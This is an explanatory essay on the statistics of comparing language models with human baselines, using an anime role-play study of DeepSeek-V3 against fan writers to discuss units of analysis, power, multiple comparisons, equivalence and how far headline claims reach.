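In the anime-fan study, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.10 and the fans averaged 3.95. The 0.15-point gap comes from 43,200 ratings, but apparently only 20 fans wrote the human replies, and another 20 fans might have averaged 3.85 or 4.05. An evaluator has to estimate how much the gap would change with other writers, characters, scenarios and raters before calling the model better than fans.

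### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is whatever the analyst counts as one independent piece of evidence. Lazic explains in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010) that measuring the height of ten unrelated people gives ten pieces of information about a population, while measuring one person ten times gives only one. Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements as if they came from separate individuals. In Lazic's example, a researcher takes ten measurements from each of two rats, drawn from a population whose true average is 50. Treating all 20 measurements as independent gives a 95 per cent interval (a range that should contain the true value in 95 of 100 such studies) of 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true average. Treating each rat as one piece of evidence gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4, which is too wide to be useful because two rats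 reveal very little about rats in general.

The same mistake can produce a ranking of many models. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers rate how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Every rater scored every model on every sentence, for a total of 6,960 ratings. Of the 28 differences between pairs of models, 19 were statistically significant with sentences as the unit of analysis, but none was with raters as the unit. The raters preferred different models, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which rater the researchers left out.

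Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that no number of extra sentences would make a ranking from three raters reliable, but that 27 raters would be enough. Even 27 is probably too few, because the calculation appears to treat the observed differences between models as real, when the raters' disagreements alone could produce differences that large.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If Qiu and colleagues wanted to conclude only that DeepSeek-V3 outscored these 20 fans, the dialogues could serve as the unit, because the fans would not be standing in for a larger group. For a claim about anime fans in general, the unit has to be the fan.

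In the anime-fan study, each fan wrote for one character, and two raters judged only that character. If the model outscored the fan by 0.6 points when playing Gintoki, the fan may have been a weak writer, the part may have suited the model, or those two raters may have liked long answers. No analysis can separate these explanations. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) discusses a similar design, in which each participant responds to a single target of their own. It calls participant and target "completely confounded" and treats each pair as one unit. By that reasoning, the anime-fan study has 20 units, each consisting of a character, its writer and its raters.

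### What 1,200 dialogues are worth

The 20 fans produced 1,200 dialogues, which carry more information than 20 dialogues but less than 1,200 by different people. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of dialogues per writer and r is the correlation between the scores of dialogues by the same writer. With 60 dialogues per writer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1, or 6.9. Dividing 1,200 by 6.9 gives 174, so the fans' dialogues carry about as much information as 174 dialogues by 174 different fans.

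| Correlation within a writer | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 1.59 | 755 |
| 0.05 | 3.95 | 304 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 174 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 94 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 |

The preprint doesn't report the correlation, so 0.1 is only an illustration. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20 for groups of students. Dialogues by one person could easily be more alike than the results of different students in one class.

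Asking the same fans to write more dialogues hardly helps. If each wrote 600 instead of 60, the total would rise from 1,200 to 12,000, but the equivalent number of independent dialogues would rise only from 174 to 197.

Ordinary benchmarks also have this problem when several questions are about the same passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping on one reading test tripled the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance.

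### An interval for the 0.15-point gap

The simplest sound analysis compares the two players character by character. For each character, the evaluator averages the model's scores over the 60 scenarios, does the same for the fan, and subtracts. This gives 20 gaps, whose average is 0.15. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that average, determines the uncertainty:

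95% interval = average gap ± 2.09 × standard deviation ÷ √20

The multiplier is 2.09, slightly more than the familiar 1.96, because 20 gaps give only a rough estimate of the spread.

| Assumed standard deviation of the 20 gaps | Margin either side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | −0.04 to 0.34 |

Both standard deviations are assumed for illustration. DeepSeek-V3's lead is barely significant with the first and not significant with the second. If the public dataset records scores by character, anyone can replace them with the real value in a few minutes.

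Suppose the true value is 0.3 and the gaps for single dialogues correlate at 0.1 within a character. The correct margin is then almost three times the 0.05 that an analyst would report after counting all 1,200 dialogues as independent. The analyst's interval of 0.10 to 0.20 would make the result look more decisive than it is. Even the correct margin doesn't account for bias from who volunteers.

Subtracting within each character also removes some noise. Strict raters lower both players' scores and leave the gap alone. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing when two models answer the same questions. If their scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance, the square of the standard error. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.)

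### Mixed-effects models

Comparing by character treats the 60 scenarios as fixed, so the interval doesn't account for how the result might change with different scenarios. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) revives psychologist Herbert Clark's 1973 warning about this problem. Two experimenters who compare how people respond to nouns and verbs, each using a different handful of words, can find statistically significant differences in opposite directions. This can happen because each result holds only for the words tested, not for nouns and verbs in general.

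A mixed-effects model allows for people and items at once. For the anime-fan study it could take this form:

score = a + g·x + P + P′·x + S + S′·x + e

The variable x is ½ for a reply by the language model and −½ for a reply by a fan. The overall average is a, and g is the average gap between model and fan, which the evaluator wants to know. Both are fixed effects, meaning single values that apply to the whole study. P raises or lowers both players' scores for one character, for instance because its raters are generous. P′ changes the model's lead for that character, for instance because the fan who plays it writes unusually well. S and S′ do the same for each scenario, and e is whatever remains.

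P, P′, S and S′ are random effects, meaning that the software treats the writers and scenarios as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each effect varies. P and S largely cancel out of the comparison because they affect both players. P′ and S′ don't cancel out. Only adding writers can average out P′, and only adding scenarios can average out S′. If a study used two scenarios and a thousand writers, the result for a third scenario would still be uncertain.

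Some comparisons of people with models already include both participants and items as random effects. One is *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), which tested how people and models apply grammar to invented words. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* included only raters as random effects, so its statistical results extend to other raters of that one negotiation script, but not to other scripts or scriptwriters.

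If only one fan plays each character, the analysis can't separate the effect of the fan from the effect of the character. With two or three fans per character, the evaluator could add a separate term for the fan and find out whether the model's lead depends more on the fan or on the character.

### Why the best of several models looks better than it is

Suppose five models are equally good and the average score of each has a standard error of 0.07. The top score belongs to the luckiest model, so on average it will be 1.16 standard errors too high, or about 0.08 points. The excess would be 0.04 with two models and 0.11 with ten. These figures assume that each model's luck is independent, and the excess is smaller if all of them benefit from the same generous raters.

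The five shortlisted models in the anime-fan study averaged 3.95, the same as the fans. If the five were equally good, DeepSeek-V3's entire lead would be luck. That is an extreme assumption, and there is some evidence against it, since the three model judges had also ranked DeepSeek-V3 first before the fans rated anything. Luck with the fans' tastes can't explain the judges' ranking, but a lucky set of replies could, because the judges and the fans scored the same replies.

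A compromise is to pull each model's score towards the group average, and to pull it further when luck could explain more of the spread. With a standard error of 0.07, luck would explain about half of the variance among the five models, and DeepSeek-V3's lead over the fans would shrink from 0.15 to about 0.08. Five models are too few for a precise correction, but 0.08 is probably a better guess than 0.15.

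It is better to avoid the problem by using half of the scenarios to choose the best model and the other half to compare it with people, or by naming one model before the ratings arrive.

### The average fan, the best fan and the share of fans beaten

The headline result compares the best of five models with the average fan. Comparing the average model with the average fan would give a tie. The best model can't be compared with the best fan, because each fan played a different character and a high score may reflect an easy role.

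Even if all the fans had played Gintoki, the top fan's score would have overstated that fan's skill, for the same reason that the best model's score does. Among 20 equally skilled writers whose mean scores each have a standard error of 0.1, the top score will be about 0.19 too high on average. Comparing that fan with the model therefore requires new scenes, as with auditions.

The share of people a model beats is often easier to interpret than a gap in points. If the gaps average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.3 and follow a bell curve, the model wins on about 14 of the 20 characters. But 14 wins out of 20 are compatible with a true share from 46 to 88 per cent. Noise in the individual scores also pulls the observed share towards 50 per cent, so a model that beats nearly everyone by a small margin may appear to beat only two thirds.

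The average is the most precise of these measures in a small study and the best basis for planning one. It suits a claim about what a typical user would gain, but a claim about "most fans" still requires the share of fans.

### Many outcomes at once

The anime-fan study covers nine qualities and five models, which allows 45 comparisons with the fans, or 50 if diversity is included. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 45 comparisons would produce two or three significant results on average even if no model differed from the fans on any of them.

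In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference in 19 per cent of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4 per cent. Among six real models compared on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 afterwards. Holm's method gives the same protection but is a little less strict, because it applies the full correction only to the strongest result and relaxes the threshold step by step for the rest.

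With 45 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.1 per cent. If the gaps on a single quality had a standard deviation of 0.3 across characters, a lead would have to be about 0.26 points to pass. Of DeepSeek-V3's leads over the fans, only the 0.28 on experience sharing is large enough. Scores for one quality probably vary more than the average of all nine does, so even that lead might fail. Bonferroni is somewhat too strict here, because the same raters scored all nine qualities and the results tend to rise and fall together.

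Evaluators can avoid most of this loss if they choose one main outcome, such as the average of the three emotional-support qualities, publish that choice before they see the data, and present the other outcomes as exploratory. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI evaluations, includes questions about multiple comparisons and about which analyses the evaluators had planned.

### "No significant difference" and equivalence

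Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.97, just 0.02 above the fans, but this does not show that the two are equally good. If the standard deviation across characters were 0.3, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from −0.12 to 0.16. The model could be noticeably worse than the fans or as far ahead of them as DeepSeek-V3 appears to be. A small study is more likely than a large one to find "no significant difference", so a careless evaluator could make any model look equal to people by recruiting very few of them.

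To show equivalence, the evaluator first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, for example 0.10 points. The usual test then requires the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference to lie between −0.10 and 0.10. The interval is 90 per cent because the test checks each side separately at the 5 per cent level. For Claude Sonnet 4 the interval would be −0.10 to 0.14, which extends past 0.10, so the data would show neither a difference nor equivalence.

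Showing equivalence takes more people than many evaluators would expect. If the true gap were zero and the standard deviation 0.3, a study would need about 78 writers to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence. Showing only that a model is no more than 0.10 points worse than fans would take about 58.

The equivalence margin needs a justification from outside the data. One option is to show users pairs of conversations whose scores differ by known amounts and find the smallest difference that changes which one they prefer. A margin chosen after seeing the results can't establish that the model and humans are equivalent, because some margin will always be wide enough to include the observed difference.

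### Choosing the number of writers

The evaluator starts with the smallest gap that would matter, then estimates from a pilot how much the gap varies from one writer to the next. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap at the 5 per cent level, the number of writers is approximately:

writers = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)² + 2

By this calculation, a study needs 34 writers to detect a gap of 0.15 if the standard deviation is 0.3, and 58 if it is 0.4. With 20 writers and a standard deviation of 0.3, a study would miss a true gap of 0.15 more than 40% of the time.

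The standard deviation also depends on how much each person writes, because an average of ten dialogues is noisier than an average of sixty. The table continues the earlier example, assuming a standard deviation of 0.3 at 60 dialogues per writer and a correlation of 0.1 between dialogues by the same writer.

| Dialogues per writer | Standard deviation of the gaps | Writers needed | Total dialogues |
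|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 79 | 395 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 54 | 540 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 42 | 840 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 34 | 2,040 |
| 120 | 0.29 | 32 | 3,840 |

Under these assumptions, 54 fans writing ten dialogues each would give a more reliable answer than 20 fans writing sixty each, with less than half the writing. At 5 RMB per reply, total wages would be 5,400 RMB instead of 12,000. Recruiting and screening 54 people costs more, so something like 42 fans writing twenty dialogues each may be better. Shorter assignments also reduce fatigue. Together, the writers should still cover many scenarios. If several writers share a character or a pair of raters, their gaps will be partly alike, so the evaluator needs a few more writers.

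A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If eight writers produce an estimate of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, so it is safer to plan for 0.4. For the gap in the formula, the evaluator should use the smallest one worth detecting rather than the one seen in the pilot, which may be large by chance.

When several writers share characters and raters, simulation is more accurate than the formula. The evaluator generates thousands of artificial studies with a known gap and realistic variation, analyses each one as planned, and counts how often the analysis finds the gap. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to find how many participants were needed to recover the correct ranking of the systems at least 90 per cent of the time. The simulated studies recovered it 87 per cent of the time with sixty participants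 and 92 per cent with eighty. The actual study aimed for about 100 participants and recruited 106.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends a power calculation before any human evaluation and warns that it will probably call for more raters and items than language researchers typically use. If the budget covers only 20 writers, the evaluator can instead calculate the smallest gap that a sample of that size would reliably detect, which is about 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a difference of 0.1 would change the decision, the money is better spent on a narrower question, such as whether the model beats fans at playing one character.

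## Stating what the comparison does and does not show

An interval around a gap in scores shows how much of the gap could be luck, but an evaluator can still describe the result in words that claim more than the scores support. In the anime-fan study, for example, DeepSeek-V3 outscored the fans for meeting the user's needs. In an appendix to the preprint, Qiu and colleagues take this to indicate that such models have "emotional intelligence higher than the average human level". The score measured one quality of some written replies, as judged by other fans.

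### From narrow claims to broad ones

Each claim in the table goes further than the one above it and depends on an extra assumption.

| Claim | Added assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| These replies scored higher than those | The raters understood the scale and didn't know who wrote what | The blind ratings themselves |
| This model beats fans like these on such prompts | Other writers and scenarios of the same kind would give the same result | Many writers and scenarios, with an interval that allows for both |
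| This model beats fans | Fans who didn't volunteer, other characters and longer conversations would give the same result | Random invitations, several formats and more than one language |
| This model beats skilled role-players | Trained performers would do no better than the fans | A direct comparison with actors or writers who know the character and have time to prepare |
| This model gives better emotional support | Replies that raters prefer also help people more | People with real problems who report how they feel afterwards |
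| This model understands people better | The better support comes from understanding and not from a pleasant style | New tasks on which a stock reply fails, such as predicting what a particular person wants |

The order isn't strict. An evaluator could show that a model helps people more than fans do without ever testing it against an actor.

The ratings support the narrowest claim for DeepSeek-V3. They give some support to the claim about similar fans and prompts, but each character had only one writer, so the lead might disappear with other writers. The abstract refers to fans in general, although Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers mainly Chinese speakers and only two rounds of conversation. The study included no professional role-players, and results against counsellors or debaters on other tasks can't show how the model would compare with them.

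The claim about understanding is the hardest to support. In the AttuneBench pilot, people and models predicted which reply someone had preferred. This came closer to testing understanding, but the pilot covered only seven conversations.

This problem predates role-play research. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that models had outperformed people on language understanding tests and concluded that the claims lacked adequate grounds.

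### Rewriting the headline result

The preprint's main finding is that "top-performing LLMs surpass human fans in role-playing and emotional support". A version that keeps to what the researchers measured could read:

In two-round text conversations in Chinese, anime fans gave DeepSeek-V3 higher average scores than they gave 20 fan writers for role-playing (3.95 against 3.79 out of 5) and for the emotional support they saw in the replies (4.13 against 3.93). Three of the other four models also outscored the writers for emotional support, but none did for role-playing. The writers scored higher than all five models for variety. Model judges had chosen these five models from ten, using the same 60 scenarios. We did not test whether the score differences could be due to chance.

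That is too long for an abstract, but a shorter version can keep the most important limits:

In two-round conversations, anime fans rated one of five preselected LLMs above fan writers for role-playing, and four of the five above the writers for perceived emotional support.

This is 17 words longer than the original. Readers learn from it that one model accounts for the role-playing result, and that the support was as perceived by raters.

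### Performance and ability

An evaluator sees only a player's performance, which is what the player did on the task under its conditions. The evaluator has to infer the player's ability, which is what the player could do across many conditions.

Suppose a fan playing Violet, the letter writer, writes best at length. Her first draft to a lonely student is 300 characters long and includes a memory of a client who could not say what he felt. To meet the 150-character limit, she cuts the memory and keeps the advice. A reply that shares no experience can score at most 3 for experience sharing, so she loses to the model.

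If the finished app will also limit replies to 150 characters, her loss helps show how she and the model would compare in the app, but it is poor evidence that she plays Violet worse than the model does. To find out, the evaluator could have both of them answer some scenarios with a limit of 150 characters and others with a limit of 400. If her scores rise more than the model's with the longer limit, the shorter one was keeping her from showing part of her ability.

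A model can also outscore people without having the ability that the score is taken to measure. Qiu and colleagues interpret DeepSeek-V3's lead in character knowledge as a sign that the model is better than the fans at "remembering and applying" what it knows about a character. But the model had the encyclopedia entry in its prompt, so it could gain points by naming Violet's employer without remembering anything, even when the fact didn't suit the moment. A better test would remove the entry and add scenes where the obvious fact is out of place, as a mention of Luffy's ship probably would be in a conversation with a user whose father has just died.

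Researchers can make the same mistake in favour of people. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models in emotional support conversations, sorted replies from both into 15 strategies. People used the strategies more evenly, while models relied on a few. *HEART* concludes that models reproduce the form of empathic communication without the adaptive reasoning behind it. But the narrow range only shows how the models performed. Developers train assistants to be polite and consistent, so a model may be capable of strategies it seldom uses. An evaluator could check by instructing the model to vary its approach and seeing whether it does so at suitable moments.

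### Ratings and benefit

No real person sought help in the anime-fan study, so its emotional-value score measures only whether a fan reading the conversation thought a user would feel understood.

Raters often prefer models on this kind of question. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024), raters found models' replies to everyday troubles more empathic than people's, and telling GPT to be more empathic did not significantly raise its ratings. The word "perceived" in the title limits the claim to what the ratings measured. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) also found that models outscored human supporters on all five qualities it tested. It cautions that participants rated isolated replies, and recommends testing whole conversations or live ones.

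*HEART* offers a plausible reason for such results. Models write politely and fluently in an even tone, and they avoid the hesitation and bluntness of human replies. A rater may give such a reply the top score even if the person who received it feels no better the next day.

The error can also run the other way, though only the student can say whether it did. The fan who cut Violet's memory lost points for it, but the student may have needed only the advice. The model that named Violet's employer gained points for a sentence the student may have skipped, or may have enjoyed because it sounded like Violet.

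The score also leaves out the sharing of lived experience, which a user might value. *AROMA* (2026), which analyses the roles that AI takes in supporting people's mental well-being, argues that AI cannot truly fulfil some obligations of these roles, including this one. The human players in the anime-fan study had lived experience to share, but the instructions confined them to the character's experiences. The fan who plays Violet could talk about serving in the army, which she never did, but she could not tell the student about any time she had eaten alone in a canteen herself.

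An evaluator could measure benefit by recruiting people with a current, non-urgent problem and randomly assigning each to a fan, a model or a neutral chat. Participants would report their mood before the chat, after it and a week later, along with whether they had done what they planned, such as phoning home. Blinding is less clearly desirable here than in a comparison of texts, because app users generally know they are talking to a machine, and that knowledge may change how much a kind reply helps. If the claim is about real use, participants should also know whether they are talking to a machine.

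Such an experiment is expensive because detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups takes about 390 people in each. One chat may also be too short a test, as Tan, Xiong and colleagues argue. They propose tracking a user's emotions over time instead of scoring short, fixed dialogues. Ratings remain the affordable choice for most evaluators, who can simply report that raters found the replies more supportive.

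### How a human baseline ages

*STREAM (ChemBio)* describes human performance as a more static point of comparison than the scores of recent models. If developers compare each model only with the one before, they can miss how much small improvements add up. Comparing every model with the same twenty fans' replies from 2025 would make the total change easier to see.

Their average of 3.95 is less durable, because it depends on the prompts, the raters and the scale. Suppose a new, stricter panel scores a 2027 model at 3.90 and would have given the fans 3.75. The model is ahead by that panel's standard, but it would look slightly worse than the fans if compared with the old 3.95. Changing the scale so that it no longer rewards every story fact would also shift the scores, probably by different amounts for people and models. If the evaluator replaces the scenarios, the old replies answer messages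 that the new model never received.

The remedy is to keep the human replies and have them rated again, blind, alongside the new model's. At the anime study's rate of 1 RMB per dialogue, rating all 1,200 fan dialogues twice would cost 2,400 RMB, and rating a new model's dialogues would cost another 2,400 RMB. The original study spent 45,920 RMB on its human participants. The new model must also be tested with the same conversation partner, GPT-4o, which wrote each user's second message. Companies retire models, so an evaluator who wants a lasting baseline should use a model whose weights anyone can keep as the conversation partner.

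One drawback of fixed prompts is that models can train on them. Qiu and colleagues made their dataset public, so newer models may have trained on the scenarios and even on the fans' replies. Holding back a third of the scenarios would let an evaluator check whether a model does suspiciously well on the published ones.

A finding that humans outperform an old model goes out of date much faster than the human baseline itself. *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (2024) tested whether people could tell human replies from those of role-playing models, and found that moving from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo markedly improved the role-play. A single upgrade like this could have overturned a finding that humans did better.

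Findings that a model outscored the fans hold up longer than findings that models fall short of them. One example is enough to show that a model can outscore these fans, and that remains true even if later models are worse at role-play. But the claim that models are less varied than fans covers every model, so the next release could refute it.

### What to report

*STREAM* has three items on human baselines, each with a minimum and a higher standard for full credit. All three suit role-play well.

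| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit | The anime-fan preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias | Describes recruitment but not self-selection, and some figures conflict |
| Their results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing these statistics, and differences from the model's test | Gives averages without uncertainty, and two accounts of the instructions |
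| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems | Gives the pay but no times, and leaves access to the character profile unclear |

The preprint meets the minimum for reporting who the participants were and how they performed, but not for reporting the conditions they worked under. *STREAM* warns that a poorly motivated human sample can set the baseline too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. In role-play, the same flaw makes a model look more skilled than it is.

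The *STREAM* standard has separate items for human graders, covering who they were, how they worked and how well they agreed. It also calls for evaluators to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered that in advance. But it assesses only the reporting, so a study that fully describes a weak baseline can get full credit, and readers still have to judge the design.

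*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* recommends publishing each person's answers too. Others can then calculate the results of the best and worst participants, or combine the scores differently.

Current practice falls well short of these standards. *Evaluation Cards*, which combines public records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, found that 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark's documentation filled the equivalent of about three of 28 fields. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers could rarely compare reports from different parties.

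Qiu and colleagues report their basic settings better than most. They give the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, as 0.7 and the maximum length as 256 tokens. They also print their prompts and many example replies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reports across the AI industry were weak on example items and on details of how evaluators prompted the models.

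*Evaluation Cards* also traces each overall score to the part of the test and the measure behind it. For the anime-fan study, this would lead a reader from the claim that models "surpass human fans in role-playing" to the speech-style score, where only one model in five was ahead.

The checklists that conferences require are less thorough. According to *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), ACL, where the revised anime-fan study appeared, uses a checklist that addresses 8 of 22 common concerns about evaluation. The checklist of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, addresses 6, and 14 concerns appear in neither. In their checklists, both conferences do ask authors to justify the scope of their conclusions.

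A complete account can still be short. The example below describes an invented study in which fans and a model play Gintoki.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Viewers of *Gintama* rated Model M's replies slightly higher than those of fans from two online servers, in two-round chats. |
| Players | 42 adult fans. None had worked as an actor, writer or counsellor. |
| Recruitment | We invited 600 randomly chosen server members. 80 accepted and 42 finished. Active members were probably more likely to accept. |
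| Task | Each fan wrote 40 replies of up to 150 characters, two for each of 20 scenarios. The model answered the same opening messages. |
| Time and resources | No time limit; median of 6 minutes per reply. Fans had the same character profile as the model and could search the web but not use a chatbot. |
| Pay | 6 RMB per reply, or about 60 RMB an hour, without a bonus. |
| Differences | Fans could remember their earlier replies and the model could not. We revised the model's prompt twice on practice scenarios, and fans received feedback on two practice replies. |
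| Model | Model M, version of 3 March; temperature 0.7; maximum 256 tokens; one attempt per reply. |
| Raters | 28 viewers recruited elsewhere, each rating 120 dialogues blind. Two rated each dialogue (weighted kappa 0.45). They later guessed the author correctly 61% of the time. |
| Result | Model 3.95, fans 3.80. Difference 0.15; 95% interval across writers 0.04 to 0.26. |
| Plan | We registered overall quality as the main outcome. An interval that included zero would have meant no claim of a difference. |
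| Limits | No real users took part. The result may not hold for other characters or longer chats. |

The entry on differences will often be the most useful one, because a reader can't reconstruct it from the data.

### Contests and collaboration

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to judging AI systems by whether they beat humans. Machine-learning researchers usually treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this steers developers towards replacing people and neglects skills that a good partner needs, such as asking questions and admitting uncertainty. They would rather measure how much more people achieve with AI than without it.

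Results for AI alone can be a poor guide to how well people and AI perform together. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which making an AI more accurate could leave the human–AI team worse off, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. In a creative writing experiment they describe, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the drafts, because they stuck too closely to its version.

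Their proposed first study would compare four ways of fixing real software problems: a programmer alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. It would also test whether the programmers could solve more or fewer problems unaided afterwards. A role-play version could compare a fan alone, a model alone, a fan who gets the model's comments on a draft, and a fan who edits the model's draft. The anime-fan results suggest that a combination might work, since the fans' replies were more varied and the models' replies met users' needs better. But fans who edit might keep the model's repeated phrases, such as "Hmph", and lose that variety.

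Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that testing with people is slower and more expensive than using a fixed set of questions, and that participants vary in their skill at working with AI. They suggest simulated partners for early rounds and real participants for systems close to release. Their case is weaker on the link from benchmarks to jobs. They say economic models seldom examine how leaderboards and publication norms direct research, so their claim that different tests would lead to less replacement of workers is plausible but unproven.

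Contests also show whether a model can take a person's place, which tests of teamwork can't. A counselling school that wants to replace the students who play clients needs to know how well the model performs without them. Someone using a companion app gets the model's reply without a fan editing it first. People who worry about replacement have a particular interest in contests because the results show which work is at risk. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They don't propose to abandon tests of AI alone, but complain that the field often treats them as the only tests worth running.

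A study of teamwork between people and a model still needs to test each of them alone. Suppose fans score 3.95 alone and 4.10 with a model. If the model alone also scores 4.10, the fans added nothing to the score, but an evaluator who never tested the model alone could mistake the result for successful collaboration.
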